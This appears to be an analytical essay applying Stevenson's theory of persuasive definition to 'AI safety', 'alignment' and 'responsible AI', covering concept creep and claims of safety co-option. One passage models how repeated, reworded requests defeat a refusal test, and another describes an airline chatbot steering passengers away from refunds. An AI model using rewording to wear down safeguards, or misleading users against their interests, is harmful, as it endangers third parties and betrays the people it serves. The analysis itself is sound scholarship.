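# Persuasive definitions of "AI safety", "alignment" and "responsible AI"

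## What a persuasive definition is, and the three AI terms examined

A persuasive definition changes what a familiar word describes but keeps the approval or disapproval the word carries. By applying an admired word to something new, a speaker can transfer some of that admiration to it. The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) introduced the idea in a 1938 essay, with examples from poetry, theology and the history of ethics.

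The terms "AI safety", "alignment" and "responsible AI" all seem open to persuasive definition. Companies, governments, researchers and campaigners use them, often for different things, and critics have accused some of these users of changing what the terms mean while keeping their favorable associations. Whether those users did this, and whether anyone planned the change or it came from many separate choices, depends on what counts as a persuasive definition.

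### Stevenson's account

Stevenson held that most words work in two ways. A word has descriptive content, which is what a thing must be like for the word to apply to it. It may also have approving force, the favourable attitude that the word expresses or prompts. (Stevenson's term, "emotive meaning", also covers disapproval.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes his rough test for telling the two apart, which involves comparing the word with a neutral paraphrase. If "democracy" prompts more approval than "government where rule is by popular vote", the extra approval does not depend on the description and may persist when the description changes. Philosophers dispute whether approval is part of a word's meaning, but the analysis needs to assume only that a word's evaluative charge can survive a change in its factual content, as Oya (2021) points out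 in *Presentación. Las definiciones persuasivas según Charles L. Stevenson*.

In his 1938 essay, reprinted in *Facts and Values* (1963), Stevenson explains the mechanism through an invented community. There "cultured" at first meant little more than widely read and acquainted with the arts. The community came to prize those qualities, so people used the word only as a compliment, and in time the word itself evoked approval. Its meaning then became vague because people applied it to anyone they admired who had some of the qualities. At that point a man who cared little for mere reading, but a great deal for imaginative sensitivity, announced that imaginative sensitivity was the "true meaning" of culture, although nobody had used the word in quite that sense before.

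The word had gained approval through its old meaning, but by now that approval was firm enough to hold without it. The word's vagueness hid the change in meaning from listeners who might have resisted open persuasion. Stevenson called the result doubly persuasive, since the speaker took admiration away from the well-read and gave it to the sensitive at the same time. The effect also tends to last, because it becomes part of people's habits of speech.

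Words like "real" and "true" often signal a persuasive definition. Stevenson quotes a character in Aldous Huxley's novel *Eyeless in Gaza* who mocks brewers for praising "true temperance", which includes claret with every meal and whisky afterwards. But a speaker can also redefine a word without offering any definition. Nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet" used a very narrow sense of "poet" to deny him an honour. Most persuasive definitions in practice are tacit like this one, so the reader has to work out the definition from what a speaker includes and leaves out.

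Stevenson counted a definition as persuasive only if the change in meaning causes the change in attitude. When people who disapproved of Germany in the 1930s began to use "fascist" as an insult, the attitude came first, so the change in meaning was not itself persuasive. He also excluded the ordinary technical definitions of science, even though a scientist who names something invites others to take an interest in it. Persuasive definitions differ from these in how much the speaker needs the particular word. A speaker who would accept any label, provided the listener sees the distinction, is not relying on the label's approving force, unlike an organisation that would sooner change the content than give up the name.

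### The friend who lacked "culture", and the question of purpose

A shorter version of the example comes from Stevenson's later book, *Ethics and Language* (1944). *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry from ICAR, a French laboratory that studies language and interaction, retells it. Two people, A and B, discuss a mutual friend. A lists the friend's faults in education, conversation and literary reference, and concludes that he lacks culture. B answers that the friend has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and so has a deeper culture than many people with better schooling. Neither doubts that culture is a good thing. B changes what "culture" covers so that A will think better of the friend.

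Stevenson adds in the same passage that people use such definitions "consciously or unconsciously", and the 1938 essay likewise allows for an unconscious purpose. A persuasive definition therefore requires a purpose, but the speaker may not notice it. (The 1938 essay also mentions a "deliberate effort" to sway people, which is hard to square with unconscious purposes.) On his stated definition, a manager who sincerely believes that "safety" has always meant the work her own team does can give a persuasive definition without lying. If she changes the word's content in order to benefit from its approval, she is also engaging in strategic redefinition. If the content changes without anyone having a purpose, conscious or not, there is no persuasive definition, although the old approval may still carry over to the new content. Evidence that a word's content has changed is therefore not enough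 to prove that anyone meant to change it.

ICAR's entry objects that Stevenson treats only B as a persuader, though A also relies on a definition, the traditional one, and uses it to exclude the friend. The objection is partly right, because the older sense of a word is not neutral just because it is older, and the people it flatters have reasons to defend it. But A has not changed the word's meaning, and Stevenson's term applies to changes in meaning. The objection is stronger when a term has no settled older sense. To show that B changed the meaning of "culture", one has to know what it meant before, and that is much harder to establish for a term as new as "AI safety".

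### The converse case

A speaker can also keep a term's descriptive content and change only the approval it carries. In the 1938 essay, the friend of sensitivity could instead have said that culture is only fool's gold and that imaginative sensitivity is the true metal. "Culture" would still mean wide reading, but people would think less of it. Stevenson later called this device the persuasive quasi-definition (Aberdein, 1997, *Persuasive Definition*). It can also improve someone's reputation without any change in their behavior. Macagno and Walton (2008), in *Persuasive Definitions*, cite Stevenson's example of a speaker who describes a "blackguard" as a most interesting person who does not live within the narrow limits of virtue.

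Stevenson kept this device separate because it relies more on tone, gesture and metaphor than on definition. In practice it is easy to confuse with persuasive definition, since both can serve the same end. In his example, people who have soured on some parts of democracy may keep the word's content but gradually stop using it as praise, or they may keep the praise and quietly restrict the word to the parts they still like. A listener who hears only that they now speak differently about "democracy" cannot tell which has happened.

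### How other definitions differ

The word "cultured" also shows how persuasive definitions differ from dictionary and stipulative ones. A dictionary definition reports how people already use a word, so defining "cultured" as "widely read and acquainted with the arts" is correct only if Stevenson's community used the word that way. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning with no commitment to earlier use, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains. For example, a sociologist might write that "cultured" in her survey will mean having visited a museum in the past year. That definition can be a poor choice but can't be false.

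A precising definition starts from a word's established use and makes the vague part more exact. A foundation that gives grants to "cultured" applicants, for example, might count as cultured anyone who reads twenty books a year and has taken a course in the history of art. A persuasive definition, such as "true culture is imaginative sensitivity", is worded like a dictionary entry but departs from established use almost as freely as a stipulative definition. Its purpose is to redirect people's admiration for culture toward imaginative sensitivity.

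These kinds overlap. Hitchcock's practical guide *Definition* (2020) separates three things a person may do in defining a term (report a use, stipulate one, or advocate a position) and adds that one definition can do more than one of them. If the sociologist goes on to announce that most of the city is "uncultured" and should be ashamed of itself, her museum test, which was harmless as a stipulation, now relies on the disapproval attached to the ordinary word. The foundation's definition would also be persuasive if its trustees settled on twenty books because they knew whom that would exclude. By Stevenson's account, most persuasive definitions work this way. In the 1944 passage he says that they normally make a term more precise "within the boundaries of its customary vagueness". The wording of a definition is therefore weak evidence of its kind, and one has to look at what the speaker does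 with it next.

Pruś and Aberdein (2022) argue in *Is Every Definition Persuasive?* that some definitions are not. They call a definition persuasive when someone puts it forward to support a claim in a discussion and an alternative definition is available. Equating energy with mass times the square of the speed of light does not normally meet that condition. Their test is looser than Stevenson's because it does not require the word to carry any approval. This difference hardly matters for the three AI terms, which all carry approval, and this report uses Stevenson's narrower sense from here on. Philosophy Pages' *Definition and Meaning*, a teaching text on logic, allows persuasive definitions no legitimate use, while Stevenson wrote that to point out persuasion is not necessarily to condemn it.

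### The three terms

**AI safety.** People call a bridge, a drug or a street safe to commend it as something that will not hurt them. Engineers of cars, aircraft and medical devices brought the word into AI when they applied their established methods to products that contain machine learning. Separately, researchers who worried that people might lose control of very capable systems used it for the study of that danger. The word alone does not specify what a system is safe from, or for whom.

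**Alignment.** Wheels are in alignment when they line up with the axle, and colleagues are "aligned" when they want the same outcome. The word implies approval, though more mildly than "safe" does. The worry behind the AI term predates it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. In the mid-2010s the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, helped to make "alignment" the usual name for the problem. Macagno and Walton observe that a relative term such as "excellence" may need a stated discipline to have a definite meaning. "Aligned" likewise needs a statement of whom or what the system is aligned with. The candidates include the user, the developer, the law and humanity at large, and a system aligned with one of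 them may work against another.

**Responsible AI.** "Responsible" can be praise for being careful and conscientious, or it can mean having to answer for what one does. Large technology companies and public bodies began using the phrase "responsible AI" in the late 2010s as a heading for their published AI principles. The phrase doesn't specify to whom anyone is responsible, and it blurs the two senses, though an organisation may be careful by its own standards and answerable to nobody. Stevenson observed that voters can hold a candidate to hardly anything if he offers them "justice" without first explaining what he means by it, and the same is true of "responsible".

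### The safety-science definition

Of the three terms, only "safety" has an established technical sense. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) adapts a definition from safety engineering, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This definition depends mainly on what counts as harm and how much risk people find acceptable.

Harm in this field once meant physical damage, first to people's health and then to property. Engineers later added psychological injury and damage to the environment. Discussions of AI now often include discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. This widening resembles what psychologists call concept creep. Habli accepts the broader definition but wants to keep the specialist methods that engineers developed for physical and psychological harm.

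Acceptability matters because nobody can avoid all harm. Risk, in the technical sense, is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, but that calculation doesn't show how much risk people should accept. Habli treats that as a social decision and asks "unacceptable risk to whom", and in exchange for what. He wants the people a system affects, or representatives they trust, to help decide. Even estimating the risk is hard for general-purpose AI, because engineers estimate the likelihood of harm for a stated use in a stated setting, and Habli writes that developers of general-purpose systems often deliberately avoid stating one.

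A speaker can therefore change what "safe" means by choosing which harms count or how much harm is acceptable. Suppose a hospital's triage program injures one patient in 100,000 and ranks patients from one district below equally sick patients from another. Its maker can call it safe by counting only the injuries, or by counting both harms and setting the acceptable level at whatever the program already causes. Either definition lets the maker use a reassuring word without changing the software.

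Habli's definition is not neutral. He lists its components under the heading of "authentic" AI safety, and he criticises both people who play down present dangers and an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats". His "authentic" is similar to Stevenson's "true". But he sets out and argues for each part of the definition, and engineers used its core long before AI companies had any stake in the word. The definition helps locate which part of "safety" a speaker has changed, though it does not settle who has the better claim to the name.

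### Five things to do with a valued word

A speaker who finds that a valued word no longer suits can redefine it or stop using it, but stopping has a drawback. Stevenson thought that Spinoza kept the word "God" for his impersonal Substance partly because dropping it would have left readers' wonder and humility with no object. A speaker can also narrow a word's meaning and build the narrower sense into the language of a policy at the same time, as Ronald Reagan did when he defended cuts to social benefits by speaking of the "truly needy".

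| What the speaker does | An example from outside AI |
|---|---|
| Keeps the word and changes its content | George H. W. Bush's definition of "wetlands" left out some wetlands, so that investors could develop them |
| Keeps the content and changes its standing | Someone describes cowardice as a reasonable way to protect oneself and one's family |
| Drops the word | Spinoza could have written that there is no God, only Substance (he chose not to) |
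| Replaces it with another word | A builder sells an empty house as a "home" |
| Puts it into the name of a policy | The US Congress named its 2001 surveillance and counter-terrorism law the USA PATRIOT Act |

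## How a redefined word persuades, and when that is objectionable

A speaker who redefines a valued word gains something only if other people keep responding to the word as they did before. People usually respond to "safe" by approving or accepting whatever it describes. Regulators license safe drugs, parents buy safe car seats, and a company's board lets its engineers release a safe system.

### The release argument

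1. A company may release a system that is safe.
2. A system is safe if it passes test T.
3. This system passes test T.
4. So the company may release this system.

The conclusion follows if "safe" means the same thing in the first two lines. Most people would accept line 1, but with the ordinary sense in mind, roughly the one that Habli takes from engineering: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. In that sense, line 2 makes the bold factual claim that any system that passes T poses an acceptable risk, and it would need evidence. If line 2 is a definition instead, it needs no evidence, but then line 1 means that a company may release any system that passes T, which nobody has agreed to.

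Suppose that T measures refusals. Testers send a model a large set of harmful requests, such as requests for help with poisoning somebody, and the model passes if it refuses at least 99% of them. One model refuses 99.8%, so it passes comfortably. After the release, people send it a million such requests. It answers 0.2% of them, which is 2,000. (A model that had only just passed would have answered 10,000.)

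T can't settle whether 2,000 answers are acceptable, because it leaves out most of what that depends on. It doesn't measure severity, so 2,000 rude limericks count the same as 2,000 workable poisoning plans. It doesn't measure volume either. If traffic grows tenfold, the model answers 20,000 harmful requests and its score stays at 99.8%. T also leaves out persistence. If every attempt has an independent 0.2% chance of success, someone who rewords the same request 500 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a person who learns from each refusal will probably do better than that.

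None of this counts against tests with thresholds, which engineers use for bridges and brakes. But someone still has to argue from the load a bridge bore in a test to the risk of driving over it, and defining "safe" as "passes T" skips that argument. The company could supply it by claiming that a system that passes T poses an acceptable risk, and giving its reasons. Critics could then dispute the traffic forecast, the severity of the harms, or the choice of 99%. When the claim is part of the definition of "safe", a critic who objects to it seems to be quibbling about a word.

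### Three mechanisms

The release argument works by equivocation, using one word in two senses as though it had only one. Macagno and Walton call this by its traditional name, the fallacy of four terms, because the second sense adds a fourth term to an argument that should link three. They also divide the persuasion into two steps. An argument from classification applies the word to the thing (the system passes T, so it is safe). An argument from values then moves from the word to a commitment (safety is good, which is a reason to release). A persuasive definition changes the first step but not the second, which the listener accepted long ago.

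The same steps can make a word of blame lose its force. In an example that Macagno and Walton borrow from the logician Robert Ennis, John tells Mary that she was selfish to cut into a lunch queue. Mary defines "selfish" as acting on one's own desires and says that John can't condemn her for it, since everybody always does that. Ennis offers John two replies. He can separate good selfishness from bad, or he can accept Mary's definition and say that she was unfair to the people ahead of her. With the second reply, he gives up the word "selfish" but keeps his complaint. A critic of the invented release could likewise grant that the model is "safe" and ask how many poisoners it is likely to help.

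A speaker can also persuade without a new definition, by dropping the second term of a relation so that "aligned with X" becomes "aligned". Suppose an airline instructs its website chatbot to steer passengers away from refunds. The chatbot does this reliably, so an engineer can truthfully call it aligned with the airline. Someone in marketing shortens this to "our assistant is aligned". The slogan is also true in the sense the marketer intended, but a passenger who reads it will probably take it to mean aligned with passengers, or with people in general.

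Such shorthand often starts innocently. In a laboratory where everyone is training models to follow users' instructions, "more aligned" is clear without saying with whom, but problems begin when people use the phrase elsewhere. It can also make unlike things look comparable. The airline's chatbot and a passengers' association's chatbot might each score 95% on "alignment" and give opposite advice about the same ticket. A simple remedy is to ask whom the system is aligned with, and whether the claim still sounds like good news once that is stated.

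The remaining mechanism is presupposition, where a speaker takes something for granted instead of asserting it. Macagno and Walton consider using a word that presupposes a redefinition to be the subtlest strategy, because the listener never gets a definition to disagree with. In their example, the political scientist Samuel Huntington published a book in 1968 that classified South Africa, then at the height of apartheid, as a "satisfied society". When the mathematician Serge Lang attacked the book, Huntington explained in a magazine interview that the phrase had a technical meaning, which readers could not have guessed from the label alone. It covered any society whose people, for whatever reason, were not protesting, even if their lot was awful.

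Names convey approval especially well because even critics have to use them. A critic who writes that a company broke its "Safe Release Standard" repeats the word "safe", and anyone who asks whether the AI company Anthropic kept to its "Responsible Scaling Policy" repeats the word "responsible". Strictly speaking, a name presupposes only that something bears it, so people could call East Germany the German Democratic Republic without thinking it democratic. Such a name may therefore convey something closer to an association than a presupposition. An association is harder to challenge because it makes no claim that anyone could deny.

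### How long approval can outlast the old content

Persuasion by redefinition depends on people continuing to approve of a word after its descriptive meaning has changed. How long they do so depends partly on where the approval comes from. Philosophers have debated the source of such evaluation in thick terms, words such as "courageous", "cruel" and "rude" that describe and evaluate at the same time. "Safe" and "responsible" behave much like thick terms, though "aligned" is a weaker example.

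Some philosophers hold that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* defends a strong form of this semantic view, on which many, perhaps all, thick concepts entail an evaluation. Calling an act courageous would then commit the speaker to its being good in some way. In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, Väyrynen (2013) defends a pragmatic view, on which the word regularly conveys an evaluation because of general norms of conversation, not because of its meaning. Cepollaro takes a position in between and treats the evaluation as a presupposition. In *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*, Felka and Franzén argue against treating it as background to what a speaker says, although they allow that this may be right for slurs.

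If the semantic view is correct, approval should last as long as the word's conventional meaning, which could be generations. But the view also makes redefinition harder. If "safe" entails something good about the risk of harm, a speaker who applies it to a model that will help poisoners has said something false, whatever definition she gave beforehand. She can avoid the falsehood by using "safe" for a new concept without that entailment, but then listeners who go on approving have mistaken one concept for another.

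On the pragmatic view, the approval a word conveys depends on what listeners expect from people who use it, so the approval should fade as listeners hear the word applied to things they don't value. Readers who keep seeing "safe" products in accident reports, for example, should eventually take the word as a trade label. If the approval is instead a presupposition, it lasts until listeners challenge it, and politeness keeps most of them from doing so.

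The evidence is mixed. *When Meaning Becomes Controversial* (Pruś and Macagno, 2024) describes how dictionaries still define "feminism" as support for equal rights, while some people who hold that belief reject the word because they associate it with a later movement. These people's evaluation of the word follows the newer use rather than the dictionary definition, as the pragmatic view would predict. *Separating the Evaluative from the Descriptive* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2021) used experiments with ordinary speakers to test whether someone can call a person friendly and then take back the praise without contradicting herself. The evaluation was only slightly easier to take back than content that the word strictly entails, which favours the semantic view. However, the test measures how firmly approval is attached to a word at one moment, and even a firm attachment can weaken over ten years.

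The approval a word expresses also varies with the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that many writers think a thick term can change from praise to blame or become neutral, as when a situation calls for rudeness. Similarly, calling a film script a "safe choice" is a mild insult, but "safe" is reliably flattering in product announcements.

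Stevenson came to doubt that every redefinition lasts. In 1938 he had stressed that a persuasive definition fixes its effect in people's habits of speech. But in a 1963 comment, which Oya includes in the notes to his translation, he wrote that such additions to a word's meaning are temporary and that anyone who rejects the definition can easily subtract them. He contrasted these additions with a word's core meaning, which the rules of the language protect. For example, a brave person has to face danger in some way, so saying that the truly brave freeze at the sight of it would only puzzle people. The core meaning of "safe" would likewise protect it against a definition that covered kettles that regularly explode, but not against a threshold that slips from 99.9% to 99%, because that change puzzles nobody. Finding out how much approval survives such a small change takes experiments on labels,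 because no theory of meaning can tell us the amount.

### When a redefinition is objectionable

Stevenson did not condemn persuasive definitions as such. He asked only that people not confuse persuasion with rational proof. The philosopher Richard Robinson was much harsher. Pruś and Aberdein quote his 1950 verdict that a persuasive definition is "at best a mistake and at worst a lie", because it gets people to change what they value while they believe they are correcting their knowledge of the facts. His objection applies to the invented release. A board member who accepts 2,000 harmful answers because she has learned "what safety means" has lowered her standards while believing that she has learned a fact about engineering.

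Douglas Walton's defence, as Pruś and Aberdein set it out, is that Robinson's complaint applies only to concealment. When the definer's purpose is plain, listeners can treat the definition as an argument and ask for the reasons behind it. This seems right, but it gives up much of Stevenson's neutrality, since the definition in his own story of "culture" worked partly because listeners didn't notice the change.

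Macagno and Walton, too, think the trouble lies in premises that the listener never gets to inspect. Their remedy is a clarification dialogue, in which the parties stop arguing and work out what each of them means. In one of their examples, two people are deadlocked over euthanasia until they discover that one is defending the withdrawal of life support and the other is attacking lethal injections. They acknowledge that the remedy has limits, citing a study of the ancient Greek republics, where rival redefinitions of "freedom" ended in a complete failure to communicate.

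Stevenson had already described a dispute that clarifying terms can't settle. Two people disagree about whether a law is just. One uses "just" for laws with consequences A and B, the other for laws with B and C. They establish that this law leads to A and B but not C. Each has said something true in his own sense of the word, and their premises are all explicit, but they still disagree because one wants to praise the law and the other doesn't. New facts might help, for instance if one of them learned that C has side effects he dislikes, but they might not. Two engineers could agree on every number in the release example and still disagree in this way over "safe".

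David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that disputes of this kind can be legitimate. People who disagree about whether waterboarding is "torture" may know the same facts and use the word in different senses, but they still disagree about how to use a word on which laws and condemnations depend. Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. Many people in such disputes would object that they are arguing about torture, not about a word. Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers can negotiate over a word without realising it. That reply is plausible, but the theory has a more practical gap when applied to releases, because negotiation needs a second party and a company that writes T into its own policy and then grades its own model hasn't negotiated with anyone.

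The rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa goes further. Pruś and Aberdein quote his claim that virtually all new definitions of what a thing really is are persuasive, because anyone who argues for a definition wants to influence how people use the word. By that standard, the safety-science definition is advocacy too. Pruś and Aberdein object that the label "persuasive" would then no longer distinguish some definitions from others, and they offer a dictionary's account of a full English breakfast as a counterexample. This doesn't quite answer Schiappa, who was talking about new definitions, because the dictionary is describing an established meaning. Walton has a better answer. He grants that interest groups shape definitions but denies that the results are all equally justified, so some definitions of "safe" can be better justified than others even if everyone who offers one is an advocate.

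The philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed that a speaker may settle a word's borderline cases if an independent theory gives good reason for the change. Aberdein replies that the speaker may have created those borderline cases and can then exploit them. For example, an organisation that had used "alignment" loosely for years could pick the sense that suited it and call the choice a clarification. Aberdein therefore also asks the definer to make the theory behind the new sense clear, defend it, and explain why the new sense should take over the old word when a new word was available.

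Under Aberdein's test, the same definition can be acceptable for one audience and objectionable for another, and he accepts this. The variation is sensible because the test judges how people use a definition rather than the definition alone. For example, the invented company might explain T carefully in its technical report and then print "safe" on a billboard.

In *Amelioration vs. perversion*, the philosopher Teresa Marques (2018) starts from the purposes behind deliberate changes of meaning. She distinguishes revisions that improve a word's meaning from revisions that pervert it, and argues that a reviser's declared good intent is not enough to make a new meaning viable. That is a useful warning about "safety", since almost everyone who redefines it announces a good purpose. But if the reviser's declaration is not enough, somebody else has to supply the standard, and a critic can call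 any change he dislikes a perversion. Marques also asks whether power or authority plays a role.

A case about golf suggests that the body that writes a game's rules may not have the final say on what the game essentially is when someone else's rights depend on the answer. Pruś and Macagno recount how the professional golfer Casey Martin, whose circulatory disorder made long walks difficult, asked to use a cart in tournaments. The PGA Tour, which runs them, refused, arguing that walking was integral to the game. Appeal courts disagreed about whether a cart would change the nature of golf, and in 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled for Martin.

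Some changes to a concept neither improve nor pervert it. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that people often revise concepts to fit new technology, including AI, without supposing that the old concepts were defective. A safety engineer who stretches "failure" to cover a chatbot's bad advice may only be adapting the concept in this way. Dror, in *What's Wrong With "Conceptual Amelioration"?*, doubts that changing concepts does as much for social change as reformers think. If Dror is right, perverting concepts may also do less damage than critics fear. The invented model gives its 2,000 answers whatever anyone calls it. But when an institution has tied a permission to a word, as in that example, changing the word's meaning changes what people may do.

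Herman Cappelen doubts that anyone has much control over what words mean. In *Fixing Language* (2018) he also describes what he calls lexical effects, the feelings and associations that a word sets off apart from its meaning. Brand names have these effects, as do the names parents choose for children. On this view, a company could fail to change what "safe" means in English and still benefit from the word's associations. Those associations can't be wholly independent of meaning, though, because "safe" reassures people only because the things they have called safe mostly didn't hurt them. Even so, Cappelen's point casts doubt on the idea that openness about a redefinition is always enough, since a reader who knows that "safe" here means "passed T" may still feel reassured.

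### Four questions for judging a redefinition

Anyone faced with a redefinition can put four questions to it without first settling the theory of meaning.

1. Has the speaker announced the change to the people who will act on the word? Contracts do this well. As Macagno notes, the parties establish new meanings for the terms used in their agreement, so those who will rely on a new meaning know about it. A definition in an appendix informs only the people who read appendices.

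2. Has the speaker argued for it? Pruś and Aberdein, following Walton, put the burden of proof on the definer, who needs a sufficient reason to replace an existing meaning. The reason also has to fit the use. T may be an excellent way to compare two versions of a model and a poor way to decide on a release. And the definer should be able to say why "passed T", which was available all along, would not do.

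3. Does the old sense keep a name? Pruś and Macagno criticise European football's governing body, UEFA, for defining racism so that it includes belief in the superiority of a religion. One of their objections is that the definition merges racial and religious discrimination, for which English already had separate terms. Narrowing can do similar damage. If "safe" comes to mean "passes T", people need some other expression for "unlikely to hurt anyone", or they will have trouble reporting that a safe system is dangerous.

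4. Does the speaker honour commitments made under the old sense? Suppose the company had promised to release only safe systems at a time when everyone took "safe" to mean an acceptable risk of harm. The promise keeps that content. The company can ask the people who relied on it to accept a different promise, but it can't keep the original one by passing T.

The fourth question is the hardest to satisfy with careful wording because it concerns conduct. A company can announce a new definition, defend it at length, coin a new term for the old sense, and still release a system it had promised to hold back. None of the four questions is about motive. An engineer could fail all of them while sincerely believing that T captures everything that matters about safety, and a cynic could pass the first three through careful wording.

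## What deliberate redefinition and gradual drift would each leave behind

Motives are hard to observe, but a planned change in a word's meaning should leave different evidence from an unplanned one. Two papers argue that "safety" has changed its meaning in AI but disagree about why. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes a gradual widening that followed changes in the technology. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes AI companies and research groups replacing an established sense of the word with a weaker one, which makes it easier to sell AI to the military.

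### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual broadening of concepts to do with harm. He gave six examples: abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) uses bullying to explain the two directions of creep. In the 1970s the word meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. It then crept horizontally, to new kinds of case, such as bullying among adults at work, shunning and online abuse. It also crept vertically, to milder cases, so that an act could count even if it was unintentional, happened only once, or was aimed at an equal or a superior.

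A word's meaning can drift without anyone planning it. Haslam suggested that people had become more sensitive to harm, and that as severe harms grew rarer they applied the old words to lesser ones. As violent bigotry declined, for example, "racism" began to cover subtler prejudice. Sunstein (2018), in *The Power of the Normal*, makes a similar point about moral judgments in general. Whether conduct looks unethical depends on what other conduct people see, just as an object can look blue or purple depending on the objects around it.

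Psychologists have measured some of this. Haslam and colleagues report a study of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, in which several of these concepts broadened. "Addiction" became less associated with substances and more with behaviours such as gaming. But they also report that researchers who pooled studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American manual of mental disorders found no general loosening of the criteria, though some diagnoses, such as autism, had expanded. Critics had long complained of a general loosening, so a common impression that a word has widened can be wrong.

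Fearnley and Habli apply the theory to AI by comparing the safety-science definition with recent documents. Two additions to the older list of harms look to them like horizontal creep. One is systemic injustice, as when the British government's AI Safety Institute listed discrimination and influence on democracy among the matters relevant to safety. The other is existential risk, the danger that AI will cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. They find vertical creep in the treatment of mental health, since some researchers now want chatbot safety tests to cover matters milder than severe psychological injury, such as offensive language and the user's emotional wellbeing.

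Their explanation is that the products changed. A nuclear power station had clear boundaries and well-understood ways of failing, so its engineers could list most of what might go wrong. A chatbot can hold an open-ended conversation with a lonely teenager, and a recommendation system can show the same person distressing videos for hours. This explanation is plausible, at least for the milder harms, because designers of simple household appliances did not have to consider whether customers would become emotionally dependent on the product.

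The evidence shows that "safety" now has a broad meaning in AI, but it is weaker evidence that the meaning changed gradually. Haslam compared what people meant by "bullying" in different decades. Fearnley and Habli, however, acknowledge in a footnote that they also compare safety in general with AI safety in particular, and two groups can use a word differently even if neither has changed how it uses the word.

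Some of the widening was deliberate. Fearnley and Habli cite a 2023 report in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, openly urged the government to adopt an "expansive" definition of AI safety. They use "concept creep" for a result that strategy may have helped to produce, since they list strategic broadening by political actors among its causes and describe the creep of "safety" as partly "a tool" in struggles over resources and influence.

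### Whether safety science is the right baseline

Fearnley and Habli give three reasons for using safety science's definition as the baseline for measuring change: it is clear, industrial standards already use it, and many writers regard AI safety as an extension of safety engineering. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), who are among these writers, trace the field's roots to systems engineering and regret that existential risk has overshadowed that work.

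The history is more mixed than that. According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of the paper's two authors, coined "AI Safety" in 2010 as shorthand for "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering". The full name suggests an origin in engineering, but the paper gives "Machine Ethics" and "Friendly AI" as the usual earlier names for the same concerns, and it focuses on a superintelligent system whose first failure might leave no chance of recovery. It therefore sets AI safety a goal that an engineer who works with acceptable levels of risk would not set: letting no attack get past the safety mechanisms. The paper concedes that nobody can achieve this.

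*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) also describes AI safety as a young field that arose to confront the prospect of extinction, a scale of risk seldom found in engineering. If so, existential risk was already part of the field when people named it. The field's concept of safety may then come from a different tradition and share only the word with the engineering concept, even if an engineer sees it as a stretched version of his own.

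The field also began discussing harms such as discrimination earlier than the creep account implies. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compiled a list of AI failures that included a fatal self-driving car crash, photo software that labelled black people as gorillas, a racially biased program for predicting reoffending, and a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter. They considered these failures minor compared with what more general systems might do.

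Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would exclude projects that a broader conception includes, which is a reason not to let safety science define the whole field. Safety science still seems the right baseline where its standards already apply, as with car brakes or weapons, and for technical terms that AI developers borrowed from it. But the name "AI safety" has at least one other source, so a use that departs from safety science is not necessarily a change of meaning.

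### The co-option thesis

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, begin with the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. He worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr separated the job of technical experts, who estimate how large a risk is, from that of society, which decides through its political institutions how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risk that people already tolerate.

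Engineers turn limits like this into requirements for equipment. One standard scale has four levels for protective functions such as emergency shutdown. A function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed at the strictest level, and at most once in ten at the loosest.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have taken over both of Starr's jobs while borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering, a practice they call "safety revisionism". One of their examples is the safety case. In the nuclear and defence industries, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A separate analysis sets the acceptable level of risk, and the safety case has to show that the system meets it. They object that Google DeepMind's published safety framework instead uses a safety case to set that level, so a developer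 can write the standard by which others will judge its own system.

Another example is "red-teaming", which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI it usually means prompting a model to see whether it will produce something harmful, often with no particular use in mind. Khlaaf and West warn that military officials who see such familiar terms may approve a system with only "a veneer of safety". If somebody chose the terms for that effect, consciously or not, this is persuasive definition much as Stevenson described it, because the official's trust in the old procedure passes to a new one.

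Because these terms had written definitions before AI companies adopted them, it is easier to show that their content changed than to show the same for "safety" itself. The evidence that the change was deliberate is weaker. Khlaaf and West write in places that technologists "have sought to substitute" their own frameworks for traditional ones, but they also write that established principles are being weakened "purposely or inadvertently". They cite published company frameworks, defence partnerships, lobbying, and articles that urge America to stay ahead of China. This evidence supports the claim that AI companies want military customers and would gain from easier tests. But it includes no memo or witness connecting the choice of words with that gain, so Khlaaf and West infer the intent from who benefits.

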